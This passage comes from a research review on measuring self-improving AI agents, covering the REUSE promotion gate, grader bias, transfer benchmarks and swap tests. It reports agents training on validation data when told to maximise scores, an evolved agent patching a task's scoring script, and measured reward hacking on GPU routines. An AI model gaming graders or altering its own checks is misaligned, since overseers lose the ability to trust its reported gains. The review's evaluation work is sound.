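ZayxShawn tested the rule on small language models that answered school mathematics problems, while a separate language model proposed one edit to their prompt in each round. The gate used 40 problems, and a separate set of 120 was used to check whether each accepted change had helped. In one experiment, where no large improvement was available, taking every change that raised the score meant accepting 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain on the separate problems. The smallest model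 finished 4.9 points worse than it started. With the betting rule, the gate accepted less than one change per run, and accuracy barely changed.

In another experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it would be a large improvement. The betting rule accepted that one change and nothing else. When the planted instruction did less harm, the rule's caution reduced the gain to 14 points, compared with 18 for accepting every higher score. These experiments used only three to five seeds per setting, and testing on 120 problems can lead to mislabeling a change with a small effect. But those limits can't explain a difference as large as 13 or more accepted changes versus almost none.

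The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so 200 worthless candidates could still produce up to ten false promotions. The proof also doesn't cover how earlier results on the same 40 problems influence later candidates. ZayxShawn leaves that question to experiment.

### A budget for every possible history

Sun and colleagues designed a gate called REUSE to control all three sources of false promotions together. It keeps one evaluation set for the whole run, and with α = 0.05 it has at least a 95% chance of making no false promotion at all. It works as follows:

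1. Before the loop starts, the developer draws n tasks at random from the task distribution. Nothing that shapes the search may depend on them.
2. In each round, the proposer writes up to K candidates. It may use separate development data in any way it likes, and it knows the gate's past decisions.
3. The gate runs each candidate and the current version on all n tasks. It counts the wins, which are tasks that only the candidate passes, and the losses, which are tasks that only the current version passes.
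4. A paired sign test asks how likely a fair coin would be to produce at least that many wins. If the candidate is no better than the current version, each task on which they differ is at best a coin toss.
5. The candidate passes if this probability is no more than half of the error budget for the comparison. The other half goes towards a lower bound on the size of the gain. If several candidates pass, the gate promotes the one with the largest average gain.
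6. The proposer learns which candidate the gate promoted, if any. It never sees scores or results on individual tasks.

Limiting the feedback is not enough by itself, because the answer sheets reached 71% on one bit of information each, but it makes the possible leaks countable. Once the proposer's development data and random choices are fixed, its next candidates depend only on past decisions. Before drawing the evaluation set, the developer could therefore in principle list every candidate that could arise under any history of decisions. No candidate on that list depends on the evaluation tasks, so the sign test is valid for each one. Every comparison in the actual run is on the list, so the developer needs only to divide α among all the listed comparisons.

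In round t, after p promotions, the budget for one comparison is

δ = α / [t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1)]

C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds ended in a promotion. Each of those promotions could have gone to any of K candidates, which gives a factor of K^p, and one more K covers the candidates in the current round. The terms t(t+1) and (p+1)(p+2) divide the budget among rounds and numbers of promotions, so the total never exceeds α.

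The table shows the effect with α = 0.05 and eight candidates per round.

| | Round 1 | Round 10, after two promotions |
|---|---|---|
| Possible histories | 1 | 2,304 |
| Budget for one comparison | 0.0016 | 0.000000002 |
| Wins needed if there are no losses | 11 | 30 |
| Smallest gain the gate can reliably detect | 2.7 points | 4.5 points |

The last row assumes 2,000 tasks, with the two versions getting different results on 10% of them. It uses the formula √(2d·ln(2/δ)/n), where d is the fraction of tasks on which the results differ, δ is the budget and n is the number of tasks. The budget shrinks by a factor of almost 800,000 between the two columns, but the smallest detectable gain grows only 1.7 times because it depends on the logarithm of the budget. Halving the smallest detectable gain takes four times as many tasks.

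REUSE would be very strict for a developer with 50 bug reports. Even with one candidate per round, the first promotion would need eight newly fixed bugs and none newly broken. If line numbers truly fix 10% of bugs and break 2%, they would have a better than even chance of passing with about 200 bug reports.

### The experiment on forest data

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE by having Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, tune a classifier on Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest type from land features such as elevation and soil. In each of 200 rounds, the model proposed up to eight changes to the classifier's settings. Each method ran with 30 random seeds at each of two evaluation-set sizes, 2,000 and 10,000 examples. A promotion counted as false if the classifier did no better on 50,000 other examples that no method had used.

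The table compares REUSE with four other gates. Promotions are totals over 30 runs, and gains are in percentage points of accuracy on the unseen examples.

| Gate | Promotions, 2,000 examples | False, 2,000 | Final gain, 2,000 | False, 10,000 | Final gain, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of eight scores, if above the current one | 390 | 75 | 7.04 | 71 | 7.19 |
| Same gate, building on four top-scoring versions | 429 | 89 | 6.72 | 59 | 6.85 |
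| 5% test for each candidate | 193 | 4 | 6.45 | 3 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni correction | 38 | 0 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

REUSE reduced the share of false promotions from as much as 20.7% to zero. But the gate that just took the highest score made 75 false promotions and still produced a final classifier as good as REUSE's, because most of its mistakes were small and its real improvements outweighed them. In this experiment, REUSE's benefit was a shorter and more trustworthy list of changes.

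The development data also helped prevent false promotions. REUSE screened its changes on 20,000 development examples first, and in a follow-up with ten new seeds it sent only about four candidates per run to the evaluation set. A variant that tested a candidate on the evaluation set in every round also made no false promotions, but with 2,000 examples it promoted only one change per run. To check that the final test mattered, Sun and colleagues weakened the development screen. There were six false promotions in ten runs without the test, whereas the gate rejected all nine worthless candidates with it.

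The guaranteed gain was smaller than the real one. With 2,000 examples, the final classifiers were on average 7.0 points better than the original, but the best lower bound from REUSE averaged 3.1 points. With 10,000 examples, the bound averaged 5.3 points and the real gain 7.2. The experiment also covers a narrow case, in which a fixed language model adjusts another program's settings. Sun and colleagues have not yet tested REUSE on an agent that rewrites itself.

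### Test sets often survive reuse

False promotions did little harm on Covertype, which fits an older finding that years of reusing test sets have done less harm than the theory predicts. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, summarise two studies from 2019. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two widely used sets of labelled images. Models scored lower on the new images, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants can repeatedly check their models against a public leaderboard. The team compared the public rankings with the final ones, which used separate data, and found little substantial overfitting.

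One suggested reason is that competing models tend to make similar predictions, so a test set has fewer real differences to choose among than there are entries. Bertran and colleagues propose that successful methods are also simple to describe. A short description has little room for details about particular test examples.

They tested this idea with research agents that ran on a Claude Opus model and developed machine-learning models for eight tasks, with up to several hundred attempts each. The agents saw only their overall score on a validation set (data for comparing models during development). In all eight tasks, this score stayed close to the score on separate data. Another copy of the agent then summarised each successful strategy in at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce it from that summary and the training data. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original score,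 or beat it, for 38 of 41 models. In another experiment, agents that were told only whether each attempt beat their previous best did as well as agents that saw the scores.

When Bertran and colleagues let the agents see the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, some agents trained their models on the validation data. Of 102 models, 38 scored more than 10% better on the validation set than on separate data. Fresh agents working from short summaries failed to reproduce any of those 38 results, and also failed on 6 of the other 64. A developer could check a self-improving system the same way, by testing whether a new agent can reproduce the gain from a brief description of the change.

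This evidence is reassuring for large test sets and limited feedback. Six of the eight validation sets had between 5,000 and 25,000 examples, and another had 50,000. Bertran and colleagues also calculate how far a validation score can be from the truth when an agent gets only yes-or-no feedback. After 50 attempts and seven improvements on 5,000 examples, the margin is 4.7 points with 95% confidence. With 50 examples, the same formula gives a margin of 47 points, which is too wide to be useful. The coding agent also reads a log of every bug it failed to fix, which gives it far more information than a yes-or-no answer and led it to write a note about one library's time zones.

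### One task distribution, and one grader

REUSE's guarantee applies only to the distribution that the evaluation tasks came from. If those tasks are bug reports, the gate can promote a change that ruins the agent's answers to medical questions. A developer could include both kinds of task in the evaluation set, but the guarantee would then cover only the weighted average of the two scores, which can rise while one of them falls. So REUSE can show that an improvement on a stated set of tasks is probably real, but not that the system has become more capable in general.

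The guarantee also fails if the evaluation tasks influence the candidates through anything other than the gate's decisions. For example, the language model's training data may have included the tasks, or an agent may find the file that contains them. The theorem also doesn't establish that the grader is right, because it defines an improvement as a higher expected score from whatever grader the developer uses.

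Chen, Zhu and Zheng show how a biased grader can mislead both the loop and its audit. They split the error in a development score into random noise and a systematic bias b, such as a preference for long answers. The audit grader has its own noise and shares part of the same bias, λ × b. If λ is 0, the two graders have no bias in common, and if λ is 1, the audit grader has the whole bias. When the noise averages out,

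audited gain = true gain + λ × (rise in b)

Suppose a model judge grades the coding agent's explanations of its patches. Over many rounds, the explanations improve by 2 points, but they also become longer and more confident, which earns another 10 points from the judge. The development score rises by 12 points. An audit with λ = 0 measures the true gain of 2 points, one with λ = 0.5 measures 7, and one with λ = 1 measures all 12.

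Held-out tasks remove the luck from choosing changes on particular tasks, but they don't change λ. An agent that has learned to write long, confident explanations will write them for new bugs too, and a judge that favors them will again give them higher scores. A larger evaluation set only makes the estimate of the biased score more precise, and REUSE would correctly certify that the score had risen.

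Using a judge from a different company does not guarantee a low λ. When Chenyu Zhou trained a model against its own judgement, even a strict panel of three judges accepted many of the wrong answers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe MASS, in which one model served as agent, evaluator and optimiser, and an outside judge was the model that had written the practice tasks. The judges' scores rose, but results on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat.

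A developer can estimate λ only with a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as tests that run the code, a fixed set of labelled cases, or experts whose agreement with each other the developer has measured. In the example, the gain would be 2 points by the reference, 12 by the development judge and 7 by the audit judge, so λ would be (7 − 2)/(12 − 2), or 0.5. The comparison has to include work the agent produced after the loop finished, because two judges' scores may match the experts' on ordinary explanations and still both overrate ones that a loop has optimised to score well with them. For open-ended work such as research papers, there may be no reference that everyone accepts, and then the developer can't tell how much of an audited gain is bias.

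## Do gains carry over to tasks the system has not met?

REUSE's guarantee covers only the task distribution it samples from, and gains can transfer unevenly even between closely related tasks, as they did for the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents on two coding benchmarks. To find out how far a gain extends, a developer has to test the original and modified versions of the system on tasks increasingly different from the ones that guided the changes.

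### A ladder of five levels

*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines five such distances. It counts a gain as self-improvement to the extent that it carries over to tasks the system never practised, and as task fitting to the extent that it is limited to the practice tasks. The right-hand column applies the five distances to the invented coding agent.

| Level | Test tasks | For the coding agent |
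|---|---|---|
| G0 | The same tasks again | The 50 bug reports it practised on |
| G1 | New tasks of the same type and difficulty | Other bug reports from the same projects |
| G2 | Harder tasks of the same type | Bugs that span several files |
| G3 | Another type of task that needs the same main ability | Writing a program from scratch |
| G4 | A type of task that needs a different main ability | Answering medical questions |

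At G1 to G4, the test compares the finished system with the original. At G0, the system repeats a task it first attempted partway through its practice, and the test compares the two scores. A drop at G0 suggests that later changes undid something useful, or that the first score was lucky.

Xu and colleagues measure gains by the share of the remaining gap that a system closes:

share closed = (final score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

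ACE, one of the methods tested, raised its average score on new Minesweeper boards from 0.134 to 0.316. This closed (0.316 − 0.134) / (1 − 0.134), or 21.0%, of the gap between its starting score and a perfect score of 1.

This measure puts systems with different starting scores on one scale, but it can give extreme values for systems that start near the top. A system that fell from 0.903 to 0.728 on repeated tasks gets −179% because it had so little left to gain. The percentages also depend on the reference score. In a farming game, a score of 1 matches a plan found by a simple search program, and agents can beat that plan. The published percentages for new farming tasks are consistent only with a reference of 1.179, the final score of HyperAgents, another of the tested methods. HyperAgents' "100%" therefore means that it did best among the systems compared, and it may still have plenty left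 to gain.

All the tasks are games, because a program can generate fresh games at a chosen difficulty. A farming game and a card-based combat game mainly test planning. Minesweeper and Hero, a text adventure with hidden rules, test reasoning. Collecting resources in a version of Minecraft and steering a ball through a maze (Astray) test exploration. The model's parameters stay fixed. ACE adds lessons to a written playbook, AHE revises its prompts, tools and harness, and HyperAgents uses an improver to edit the agent's code.

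Pairing each of the three methods with each of the six games gives 18 pairs. The counts below are based on the published scores. Xu and colleagues report G4 results only for HyperAgents, in eight combinations of a practice game and a test game.

| Level | Results that improved |
|---|---|
| G0, same tasks | 10 of 18 |
| G1, new tasks | 16 of 18 |
| G2, harder tasks | 14 of 18 |
| G3, other tasks, same main ability | 9 of 18 |
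| G4, other tasks, different main ability | 5 of 8 |

Gains on new tasks of the practised type were common, so these methods do more than memorise particular games. At G0, however, the system did worse on a task it had already attempted in eight pairs, almost half the total. At G3, only half the pairs improved. All three methods did better at Minesweeper after practising on Hero, but slightly worse at Hero after practising on Minesweeper. A developer who tested transfer in only one direction could therefore conclude that reasoning gains always transfer, or that they never do.

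The ranking of the methods also changed on harder tasks. In the farming game, HyperAgents finished ahead of AHE at the practised difficulty (1.179 to 1.080) but behind it on harder farms (0.942 to 1.069). AHE's lead on the harder farms came from its original harness, which scored 1.073 before practice, against 0.857 for HyperAgents. Practice slightly lowered AHE's score there. In Astray, the gains also changed order. HyperAgents closed 20% of the gap on mazes of the practised difficulty, but its gap widened on harder ones, while AHE closed 7% at the practised difficulty and 20% on harder mazes. Some of these reversals may be noise, because the Astray results come from a small fixed set of mazes and the main results have no error margins.

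Some of the G4 gains are surprisingly large. HyperAgents did better at Minesweeper after practising on the farming game than after practising on Minesweeper itself. It also did better at Hero after practising on either planning game than after practising on Hero, but that was a low baseline because practising on Hero had lowered its score there.

Someone reading the changes would not have predicted this. Xu and colleagues used a language model to classify the 915 lessons and edits that the systems kept. It labelled only 14% of ACE's, 8% of AHE's and 37% of HyperAgents' as useful beyond a single game. Human reviewers agreed with 88% of the labels in a sample, although they could see them while deciding. Apparently, an instruction about one game can help with another, or a specific instruction can contain a habit that is useful more widely.

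Varied practice helped in some cases. After practising on one repeated combat task, HyperAgents scored 0.772 on new combat tasks and 0.507 on harder ones. After practising on random tasks of medium difficulty, it scored 1.433 on new tasks and 1.314 on harder ones. Practising on harder tasks did not improve its score on hard ones any further. When the difficulty rose during practice, it scored 1.080 on them.

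### Gains and scores

Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, found a similar pattern in board games. Their agents keep fixed parameters and revise their own notes, strategies and tools between rounds. After 20 rounds of Go on a small board, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 raised its score in new games from 20% to 80% against opponents at the level it had practised against, and from 0% to 50% against stronger ones. In Hex, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gained more against stronger opponents than against those at the practised level. Across models, however, gains against stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent.

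The study also measured plasticity, the gain in held-out games per unit of learning cost. On the board games combined, GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most per dollar, about five times as much as Claude Fable 5, which reached the highest scores. But in NetHack, a long dungeon game, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from about 570 to 420 with practice. Each game had its own run, so the results don't show whether notes transfer from Go to NetHack, but they do show that an agent may learn efficiently from one kind of experience and not at all from another.

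Only a comparison with the original version of a system on the same unfamiliar tasks measures whether a gain transferred. A low score on those tasks doesn't necessarily mean that it failed to. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) reviews agents that work with images, screens and robots. One of them, SEAR, is a robot system that designed its own practice. It succeeded 87.8% of the time on practised tasks with new starting positions, 33.3% on new tasks, and 28.7% in a new simulator, but the new tasks may simply be harder. Another system, SHAPER, succeeded 42.5% of the time in familiar settings and only 26.0% and 19.5% in two settings with unfamiliar target objects. Its self-improvement loop had nonetheless added more in the unfamiliar settings (6 to 10 points) than in the familiar ones (2.5 points).

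Many robotics experiments don't allow that comparison because they test on the task they train on. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) gives the example of Eureka, which optimises a separate reward for each of 29 tasks and evaluates each resulting robot policy on its own task. Success on all 29 would not show that work on one task helped with another.

### AIDE²: two loops and a hidden grade

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test a self-modified agent on benchmarks that were not used to develop it. The researchers all work for Weco AI, which sells AI research agents. Their system, AIDE², rewrites the harness of such an agent, and they compare the result with Weco's production agent, which the company's engineers developed over two years.

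AIDE² consists of one loop inside another:

1. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program and a score to improve, such as the accuracy of a machine-learning model. It writes and tests variants, guided by a public score, until it has spent a fixed number of dollars on model calls and computing. It then submits one solution.
2. A grader scores that solution on hidden data. The agent's grade is its average over all the tasks, with several runs of each.
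3. In the outer loop, Weco's production agent reads the earlier agents and their grades, and rewrites the code of the best one so far.
4. The rewritten agent replaces the best one only if its grade is higher.

Because the budget is fixed, a rewrite cannot score higher by using a larger one. Because the grading data are hidden, the inner agent cannot tune its solutions to them. But the outer loop uses the grades to choose between rewrites, so they are a development signal rather than an independent test. The tasks come from three families: machine-learning engineering, contest-style optimisation problems, and improving the harnesses of other agents. The inner agent ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the outer one on Claude Opus 4.7, and neither model's parameters changed.

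In eight days, the system produced 100 versions, counting the original, and accepted seven rewrites. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the production agent's 0.749. Srikanth and colleagues call this a sustained trend, but the number of acceptances is weak evidence for one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that a loop with 99 worthless proposals would still accept 4.2 of them on average, and under the same assumptions it would accept seven or more about 11% of the time. Two other runs of AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites, so the three runs average 4.3. The hidden data did filter out some poor changes, since about a quarter of the rejected rewrites had beaten the best agent on the public score. Outside benchmarks are needed to judge whether the accepted rewrites were real improvements.

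Four benchmarks were used to test the system on tasks it had not met. ALE-Bench consists of contest optimisation problems, MLE-Bench of machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench of research code to improve. The loop had practised on the same families of tasks, but its selection tasks included none from these three benchmarks. WeatherBench 2 supplied a task from a new field, improving the core of a physics-based weather forecasting program. The table compares the original agent, two of the accepted rewrites and Weco's production agent. Higher scores are better throughout.

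| Benchmark | Original | Version 47 | Version 85 (final) | Production agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, contest performance | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench, mean percentile | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench, improvement | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2, gain in forecast skill | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent beat the original on all four. Luck in selection can't explain this because none of the changes were chosen using these scores. The final agent's advantage over the production agent is large on ALE-Bench, but on FML-Bench and MLE-Bench the gaps are no bigger than the measurement uncertainty. The weather result comes from one task with three runs. Both evolved versions found the same kind of change to the forecasting program's numerical methods in every run, while the original and the production agent each came close at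 most once.

The changes make the transfer plausible. The original agent put its whole, growing history into every prompt. The final agent uses a short summary instead, and by the end of a run its prompts were about 7 times smaller on MLE-Bench and 50 times smaller on ALE-Bench. Under a fixed dollar budget, shorter prompts allow more attempts at almost any long task. The original agent also always refined its best solution, whereas the final agent divides its effort among five strategies and sometimes moves its best solution from one strategy to another. Like the coding agent's line numbers, and unlike its note about UTC, these changes could help on many kinds of task.

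The final agent's other changes include a rule for avoiding lucky scores and a patch for the scoring script of one selection task. The rule never changed a choice when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the outside benchmarks. The patch fixed a script that failed every test case whenever one crashed. This repair was reasonable, but it could raise the agent's grade without making it a better researcher, and an agent that can repair a scoring script might also be able to weaken one.

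The evolved harness also transferred to other models, but not equally well. With $20 per run on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the evolved harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the original. Part of the original harness's weakness at this larger budget came from 48 ALE-Bench runs that ended early because the prompt exceeded the model's context window. On MLE-Bench, the evolved harness made no clear difference to Claude Fable 5's results.

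### Less reward hacking

Srikanth and colleagues also checked whether selection by score had taught the agent to exploit scores. They tested it on writing fast routines for graphics chips, a type of task that the loop had never included. The agent saw how fast its routine ran in isolation, and the researchers then inserted it into the training of a real model. They counted a routine as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster in isolation and then either lost over half of its speed-up in training or crashed.

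By this measure, the original agent hacked in 21 of the 38 combinations of routine and training program (55%), version 47 in 15 (39%), the final agent in 12 (32%), and Weco's production agent in 15 (39%). The drop from the original agent is substantial, but the gap of three between the final agent and the production agent could easily be chance. The measure also can't distinguish exploiting the test from writing a routine that doesn't suit real training.

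The result is somewhat surprising, because the loop selected agents by score. Hidden grades may explain part of the difference, since solutions that exploited the public score earned nothing extra in the outer loop. The final agent also states in every code-writing prompt that hidden data will decide the score and that robust solutions are preferable. Srikanth and colleagues can't say which change mattered. The experiment covers only one way of gaming a score, so it doesn't show how the agent would behave if it could reach the grader's files.

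### More capability, more computing or more attempts?

Jiang lists four things that can produce a gain without learning from experience: extra computation, repeated attempts, the act of writing notes, and variation between runs. A fixed budget like AIDE²'s controls for extra computation, but the other three need their own comparisons. Jiang illustrates the problem with a benchmark for agents that operate phone apps.

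In the *MemGUI-Bench* benchmark, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to three attempts at each of 128 tasks. Agent-S2, which stores lessons from earlier attempts in a long-term memory, solved 27.3% on the first attempt and 49.2% within three. Liu and colleagues credit long-term memory with this 21.9-point gain. But two agents without long-term memory also improved over three attempts, M3A from 32.8% to 47.7% and T3A from 22.7% to 42.2%. An agent whose results vary between attempts will solve more tasks in three tries even if it remembers nothing.

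A fair control removes the memory and keeps everything else the same, including the number of attempts. Liu and colleagues did this for Agent-S2 on 40 of the tasks.

| Agent-S2 | First attempt | Within three attempts | Gain from extra attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With long-term memory | 27.5% | 45.0% | 17.5 points |
| Without it | 17.5% | 25.0% | 7.5 points |

Jiang reports that the memory raised the score by 20 percentage points after three attempts. Half of that gain was already there on the first attempt, when the agent had no earlier try at the same task to remember. The other 10 points, or four tasks out of 40, look like learning from failed attempts.

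Agents given the same number of attempts can also use very different amounts of computing. Agent-S2 used about 42,000 tokens per step and M3A about 13,000. When Liu and colleagues limited the tokens for each task, M3A's success rate within three attempts fell from 47.7% to 21.9%, and Agent-S2's fell from 49.2% to zero. Which agent is better therefore depends on the token budget, so a claim that memory made Agent-S2 more capable needs to include that budget.

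To control for the act of writing, a developer could let an agent write notes, then delete them before the next task. Any remaining gain would come from something other than the stored lessons, such as the planning that writing encourages.

Variation between runs is a particular problem for systems that learn as they go, because an early accident affects every later note. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) compared agents with and without memory-based self-improvement and found that these methods increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 cases, by more than half in 11 of them. The paper's plain agent, which had no memory, also outperformed the memory-based agents from earlier work, and adding memory to it brought no consistent gains. A loop that starts from a weak agent can look impressive by finding improvements that a competent engineer would have made at the start,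 which is a good reason to include a baseline like Weco's production agent.

For this reason, *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of robot skills, calls a gain self-improvement only when it is measured against a control lineage, a parallel series of versions. Such controls often reduce the claimed gain. In *Hyperagents* (2026), a system that began with agents evolved in other fields scored 0.640 on grading olympiad mathematics after 200 rounds, while the same system starting from scratch scored 0.610. The confidence intervals, 0.550 to 0.720 and 0.510 to 0.680, mostly overlap.

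Controlled comparisons can also support a claimed gain. Jiang describes Flex-RSI, which compares evolving and non-evolving agents at matched budgets and scores each agent once on hidden tasks, after its run has finished. Edits to the harness raised the score on the hidden tasks in six of seven pairs. If the edits made no difference, a result at least that good would happen about 6% of the time.

Another useful control is to withhold the grader's verdicts. In PhysRSI-eval, a robotics test that Jiang also describes, agents succeeded in 15 of 36 late attempts with the verdicts and 5 of 36 without them. An agent that improves only while a grader corrects it may still be useful, but we should not expect its gains to carry over to tasks that have no grader.

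### What a set of outside benchmarks can support

If a system's gains transfer to outside tasks, it has learned more than the tasks used to select its changes. Transfer supports a claim about general capability only as far as the outside tasks represent the range the claim covers. All four of AIDE²'s outside benchmarks give the agent a program and a number to raise, so they provide evidence about improving code against a measurable score, but little about work without one, or about medicine and law.

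Whether a task counts as new also depends on how tasks are classified. Weather forecasting is a new subject for AIDE², but speeding up or correcting a numerical program is the kind of work it had practised. Xu and colleagues sort games by the main ability each one needs, and a different sorting would move results between G3 and G4. Majumdar's definition of generality includes this dependence on a task distribution, and calling a benchmark "out of distribution" doesn't remove it.

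Gains on a few benchmarks establish little about how widely a system has improved. Suppose a developer lists all the fields that matter, draws four at random, and finds a real gain in each. With 95% confidence, the developer can conclude only that the system has improved in at least 47% of the fields, because a system that had improved in just 47% would pass all four tests about one time in 20. Ten gains out of ten would raise the figure to 74%, and it would take 59 out of 59 to reach 95%. Researchers rarely draw benchmarks at random, instead choosing ones that exist, have automatic scoring and suit their system, so even 47% would be too generous for AIDE².

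Each benchmark is also a narrow sample of its own field. Jiang cites robot models whose success rate on LIBERO, a standard set of household tasks, fell from more than 90% to 0.0% when researchers perturbed the tasks. A version that gains ten points on such a benchmark may do no better when the tasks are changed.

Tests of transfer usually look for gains, but a change can also make a system worse at other tasks, as many changes did in RSI-Env. Srikanth and colleagues tested only tasks that involve improving code, so their results don't show whether the evolved harness would make the same model worse at, for example, answering questions. If a new harness does cause such losses, the developer can keep the old one for other work. After a parameter update, the developer needs to test for losses well outside the field where the gains appeared.

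## Has the system become better at improving itself?

AIDE²'s final agent did better research than the original on benchmarks that had no influence on its selection. Rewriting a research agent is itself a kind of research, so the final agent may also be better at improving agents. But the benchmarks didn't test this, and a loop can keep producing better systems for a long time even if the improver never changes.

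The size of the gains over time also doesn't show whether the system has become better at improving itself, because the improver and the system it works on change together, as they did in the coding agent.

### Two states with the same score

Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example of a system that scores zero in two different states, A and B, where a state means everything about the system except its improver. Any improver raises the score by an average of 0.1 from state A and 0.8 from state B. If a developer sees the earlier improver work on A and the later one work on B, the later improver will seem eight times as effective, although the two would do equally well from the same state. Comparing only states with equal scores would not reveal the mistake, because A and B both score zero.

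Other explanations fit the same observations. The table gives three.

| Explanation | Earlier improver from A (observed) | Later improver from A | Earlier improver from B | Later improver from B (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal skill, and B is easier to improve | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The later improver is better | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| The later improver is worse | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

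The two observed columns are the same in every row, so the developer can't choose between the explanations without the two in the middle.

More runs may not show whether the improver has become more skilled. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that if each state always comes with the same improver, the results of any number of runs, from any starting points, are consistent with the improver making no difference. The proof depends on that strict pairing, so if chance or a different history sometimes brings a later improver to an earlier state, the runs do contain some information about its skill. But a loop that changes its improver only through its own accepted edits comes close to the strict case.

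### The swap test

A developer can fill in the missing columns with an experiment. The swap test runs an earlier and a later improver from the same starting system with the same budget, and then audits what each produces:

1. Freeze both improvers. If they may keep changing during the test, *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends fixing the rules for those changes in advance and treating them as part of the improver.
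2. Choose a starting system and make two identical copies of it, one for each improver.
3. Give both improvers the same budget, and state whether it counts tokens, computing or time.
4. Let each improver change its copy until the budget runs out.
5. Audit the starting system and both successors, using tasks and a grader that played no part in developing either improver.
6. Repeat the test with new random seeds and with other starting systems. Report the difference between the two gains and its uncertainty.

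Suppose the coding agent's developer wants to test whether the round-three version is better than the original at improving agents. Each would edit its own copy of the original agent's code, and the round-three version would use its file viewer with line numbers. It should not copy its note about UTC into the new agent, because the new agent would then benefit from stored knowledge rather than better editing. Similarly, Chen, Zhu and Zheng did not count a comparison in a system called SwarmRSI as a swap test, because the system had carried parts of earlier solutions into the new tasks.

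The same method works after a parameter update, when the improver and the system it improves may be a single model. The developer can ask the old and new models to each improve the same third system, such as a harness.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* points out that a revised improver may work well only with the system it developed alongside, which is why it matters to test it on other starting systems. The paper also calls for the later improver to produce a positive gain, not just a larger gain than the earlier one. An improver that lowers the score by one point does better than one that lowers it by five, but it still makes the system worse.

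### A different question: should the improver be allowed to change?

Many researchers instead run the whole loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a frozen one. *Hyperagents* includes this comparison. A hyperagent is a program made of a task agent, which performs the tasks, and an improver, which can edit both the task agent and itself. In the frozen arm, the initial improver made every edit for 100 rounds.

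The best agents from the evolving arm reached a median accuracy of 0.710 in predicting whether a conference had accepted held-out papers, while the frozen arm stayed at 0.0. In designing rewards to train a simulated robot, the evolving arm scored 0.372 and the frozen arm scored 0.213.

This is good evidence that letting the improver change helped over those 100 rounds. It does not measure how much better the later improver was than the initial one, because the two arms soon had different agents to work on. Some of the gap also comes from formatting. The initial paper reviewer scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and it would keep scoring zero unless the improver fixed the format, however sensible the other edits were.

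### Swap tests that favoured the later improver

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) reports an early swap test. Its improver is a short program that takes a solution to a task, a scoring function and a language model, and returns a better solution. The first version asks the model for several candidates and returns the one that scores highest. The improver is then run on its own code, and each new version is scored by the average quality of the solutions it produces on a practice task.

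The improver is separate from the solutions it works on, so a swap test is easy to set up. Zelikman and colleagues ran the improver from each round on the same task with the same starting solution. The task was to learn, from examples with some wrong labels, whether a hidden subset of ten bits contains an odd number of ones. With GPT-4, average performance on new instances rose over the first few rounds. They then picked an improver from the fourth round because it did well. Without further changes, it also beat the first improver on five other tasks. The margin ranged from 1.5 points on an assignment problem to 54 points on 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle.

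Average performance fell when the language model was GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, so the method produced better improvers with only one of the three language models. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained at least 3%. The scores also had to be checked for errors. At one stage, a program returned its predictions in an unexpected array shape, and the scoring code reported an accuracy of more than 1,000%.

Tan and colleagues ran a swap test on MetaRSI, their system for scheduling changes to data, harness and model. MetaRSI works in terms. Each term starts with one system, spends a fixed budget and releases a successor. After the first term, a higher-level component used the record of what had worked to rewrite the improver. The original improver then worked on one copy of the released system and the rewritten improver on another, with the same budget and the same sealed test tasks. The original improver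 added an average of 4.9 points across four benchmarks of coding, science and mathematics, and the rewritten one added 7.2. The rewritten improver did better on all four benchmarks, by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

This result is clearer than most, but the test used only one starting system. The rewritten improver had also learned from the term that produced that system, so its advantage might be partly familiarity and could be smaller on a system it had never seen.

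Tan and colleagues continued both versions for five terms. The version with a regularly rewritten improver gained 26.2 points in total, and the other gained 20.7. Gains per term fell from 7.2 to 1.4 points with the rewriting and from 4.9 to 0.7 without it, so a better improver did not make progress accelerate. Only the second term is a swap test, because from the third term on the two improvers were working on different systems.

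*Hyperagents* tests improvers in a new field by taking hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards, freezing their improvers, and giving them 50 rounds to build a grader for olympiad mathematics. The best graders scored 0.630 on held-out solutions, compared with 0.0 for those the initial improver built. Chen, Zhu and Zheng did not accept this as a swap test, because the task agent had moved to the new field with the improver and might have been the better starting point.

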